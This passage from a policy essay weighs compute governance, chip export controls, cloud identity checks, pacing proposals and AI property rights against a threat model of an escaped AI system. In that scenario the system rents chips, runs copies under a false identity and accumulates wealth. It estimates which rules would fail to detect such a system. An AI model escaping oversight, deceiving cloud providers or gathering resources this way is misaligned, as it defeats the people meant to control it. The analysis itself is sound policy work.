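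A customer in a restricted country may not need to import a chip if she can rent one abroad. For this reason, Amodei has asked American lawmakers to block remote access from China to data centres as well as chip shipments to the country, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

Identity checks by cloud companies would address rented hardware more directly. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report any customers that train large models with dangerous hacking abilities. An AI system with no legal identity would have to borrow or invent one, which would give the company a chance to catch the deception. But the proposal did not cover domestic customers.

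We can compare these rules by applying them to the escaped system from the discussion of replication, which needed 72 H100 chips to run a very large model.

| Rule | What it measures | Would it reveal 72 rented chips running copies? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mainly operations used in training | Only if the developer discovers a serious incident and reports it |
| California's SB 53 | Training operations and the developer's revenue | Only if the developer discovers a serious incident and reports it |
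| Export controls | A chip's power and destination | No, if the chips are already in a permitted country |
| Proposed US identity checks | Foreign customers' identities and large training runs | Possibly, if the system uses a false foreign identity |

Nine servers with 72 chips in total use about 90 kilowatts, less than a thousandth of the power of a 100-megawatt data centre. A population of AI copies that grew to use tens of thousands of chips would be much easier to find. Sastry and colleagues think compute governance can still help identify the actors with the most inference capacity. But an early warning would more likely come from a bank, a cloud company's fraud team or the developer the system escaped from than from any law based on the number of operations used in training.

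### Proposals for a worldwide limit

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems above an agreed amount of compute and negotiating an international agency to enforce the ban. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is stricter and more detailed. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) together outside a monitored facility.

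The limit of 16 chips would make secret training very slow. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. The limit would do much less to prevent copying. If each chip does only 10^14 operations a second when running a model, and each token takes 2 × 10^11 operations, 16 chips could run 800 copies at 10 tokens a second, or eight copies if each needed a hundred times as many tokens. A hundred owners could each have 16 chips, and their copies could work together over the internet.

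Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their framework targets training and that controls on inference would be more invasive. They say governments must therefore act before anyone trains a model that can cause a catastrophe simply by running. OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra suggests it may already be getting late for this, at least with hacking.

The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise defeat the limits. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model that now takes 10^24 operations to train would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would need permission to train it. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and suggest using interviews and whistleblower protections to check what they are doing. Inspectors would then have to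 monitor people, which compute governance was supposed to make unnecessary.

The Berkeley professors propose a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips suitable for training and instead make chips that can only run approved models, in some cases with a model's weights built into the chip. They think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training gets more efficient. It would directly limit the creation of more capable successors, and it would leave an escaped system with little to run on if all new chips had other models built in. However, if an approved model turned out to have harmful goals, its owners couldn't correct it by retraining, and there might be many copies of it in the world.

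### Amodei's proposals for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued for slowing AI improvement without stopping it. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with employee-like access, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists three things companies might agree to limit: training compute, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI.

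*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including "speed limits" on self-improvement. One such limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself, and has delayed the start of training for its next advanced model by at least six weeks.

The effect of a wait depends on how quickly one improvement leads to another. In the growth example where each improvement produces 1.5 times as much improvement half a year later, a lead doubles in about ten months. Adding 60 to 90 days to each cycle would lengthen this to 14 or 15 months, and adding 14 days would lengthen it to 11. The wait would slow the feedback loop without weakening it, and would not limit the number of copies in ordinary use.

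### Verification, cost and control

Critics doubt that anyone could check whether China was complying. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that AI progress gives off no gases for satellites to detect, so an agreement would slow down only the United States. This underestimates how visible large data centres are, and both the treaty and the hardwired pause rely on inspecting chips and factories. The objection is much stronger against limits on algorithms, because a few researchers could develop algorithms in private. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend developing verification technology now, although they are unsure whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks.

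One country slowing down by itself would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They accept that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI abilities, give up America's lead and impose costs on industry. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Others think his proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

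*Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion article in Observer, suggests a compromise in which companies keep developing models at full speed but test them more thoroughly before release. This would deal with many risks to customers, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test.

Limits could also give too much control to whoever administers them or already has the most hardware. According to an estimate in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. A cap on training would not redistribute these chips, and their owners could still use them to run copies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve American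 dominance through "regulatory monopolies". Amodei has called for tighter chip controls, which makes this suspicion hard to dispel.

Holland & Knight says US courts might treat a pacing agreement between competitors as an illegal restriction of output, whatever its safety benefits, unless the government gave it legal protection. The Berkeley professors also warn that a pause could turn the developers of approved models into privileged monopolists.

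Scher and colleagues reply that carrying on as before would concentrate power even more, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligent system. Their argument is persuasive if such a system will be built soon and its developers can control it. If it is far off, the new inspection powers would create risks for little immediate benefit. The United States and China would at first be the only members of the treaty's governing council, so most countries would have to rely on two rivals to restrain each other.

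### Whether an AI system can own anything

All of these rules assume that the chips belong to a person, a company or a state. Legal systems currently treat AI systems as property, not owners. An AI agent can agree to a purchase, but the contract binds the person or company that uses it. Utah and Idaho have also passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. The AI system that received 100 million dollars in the opening example would therefore hold the money only as long as a legal owner let it.

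Companies may offer a way around this, because the law already lets them own property and make contracts. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set up an American limited liability company, bind it to follow a program's decisions and then withdraw, leaving no human members. Other lawyers dispute that courts would accept this. Even if courts did, the company would need a bank willing to deal with it.

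Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in their 2024 paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law should give some future AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They mean systems that can carry out long-term plans and whose goals conflict with people's. Without rights, they say, people and AI systems would each do better to disempower the other first, even though both would lose from the conflict. Merely protecting AI systems from needless harm would, in their view, change little. Economic rights would let both sides make many small trades over a long time, so each would have something to lose by attacking.

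Whether an AI system gains more from peace or from attacking people depends on how much trade with them is worth to it and how likely that trade is to continue. Suppose trade is worth 10 units a year to the system, and an attack would bring it 50 units once and end the trade. If trade has a probability p of continuing each year, its expected total value is 10/(1 − p), so peace is the better choice if p is above 0.8. Courts that enforced contracts could raise p. But if the system could do nearly everything people do, and trade was worth only 2 units a year, p would have to be above 0.96. Rights would therefore do least to keep the peace with the most capable systems, which could cause the most damage.

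Economic rights would also let an AI system accumulate resources for itself. Suppose AI systems own 1 per cent of all wealth and increase their holdings by 40 per cent a year, while everyone else's grow by 10 per cent. The AI systems would own half of all wealth after about 19 years without breaking any law. A tax or a limit on ownership could slow this, but it would also reduce the gains from trade that were supposed to keep the peace.

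### Votes and claims for copies

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) starts with what people might owe AI systems whose interests matter morally. Digital minds could multiply as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as people do over centuries. If each were entitled to support, their combined claims could soon exceed humanity's, and no amount of redistribution would be enough while they kept multiplying.

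Shulman and Bostrom also consider minds that gain far more well-being from the same resources than people do. They suggest that giving such minds 99.99 per cent of all resources and people 0.01 per cent could satisfy nearly everyone if digital minds made the world vastly richer, because people might then have far more than they do today. The suggestion is much less attractive without that growth, and people would need some guarantee of keeping their share.

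Voting rights would be especially easy to exploit. In a country with 100 million voters, an owner could win an election by running slightly more than 100 million copies on polling day. At 50,000 dollars a year for each copy, one day would cost about 14 billion dollars, if enough hardware existed. A rule of one vote per model would prevent this, but a developer could get around the rule by training many slightly different models. The rule would also give a single vote to copies that had developed different goals. A country could avoid both problems by restricting copying or by refusing AI systems the vote, though refusing them the vote would be harder to justify if they had interests like those of people.

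Property is less vulnerable to copying than votes are, because a new copy brings no new wealth. If a system with 100 million dollars makes 2,000 copies of itself, they all share the same 100 million dollars. Copying could even make AI systems poorer. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if owners keep adding digital workers as long as it is profitable, wages could fall towards the cost of running one more worker. An AI system that was free to sell its work but owned no chips would then spend almost everything it earned on rent, while one that owned its chips would collect rent from the others.
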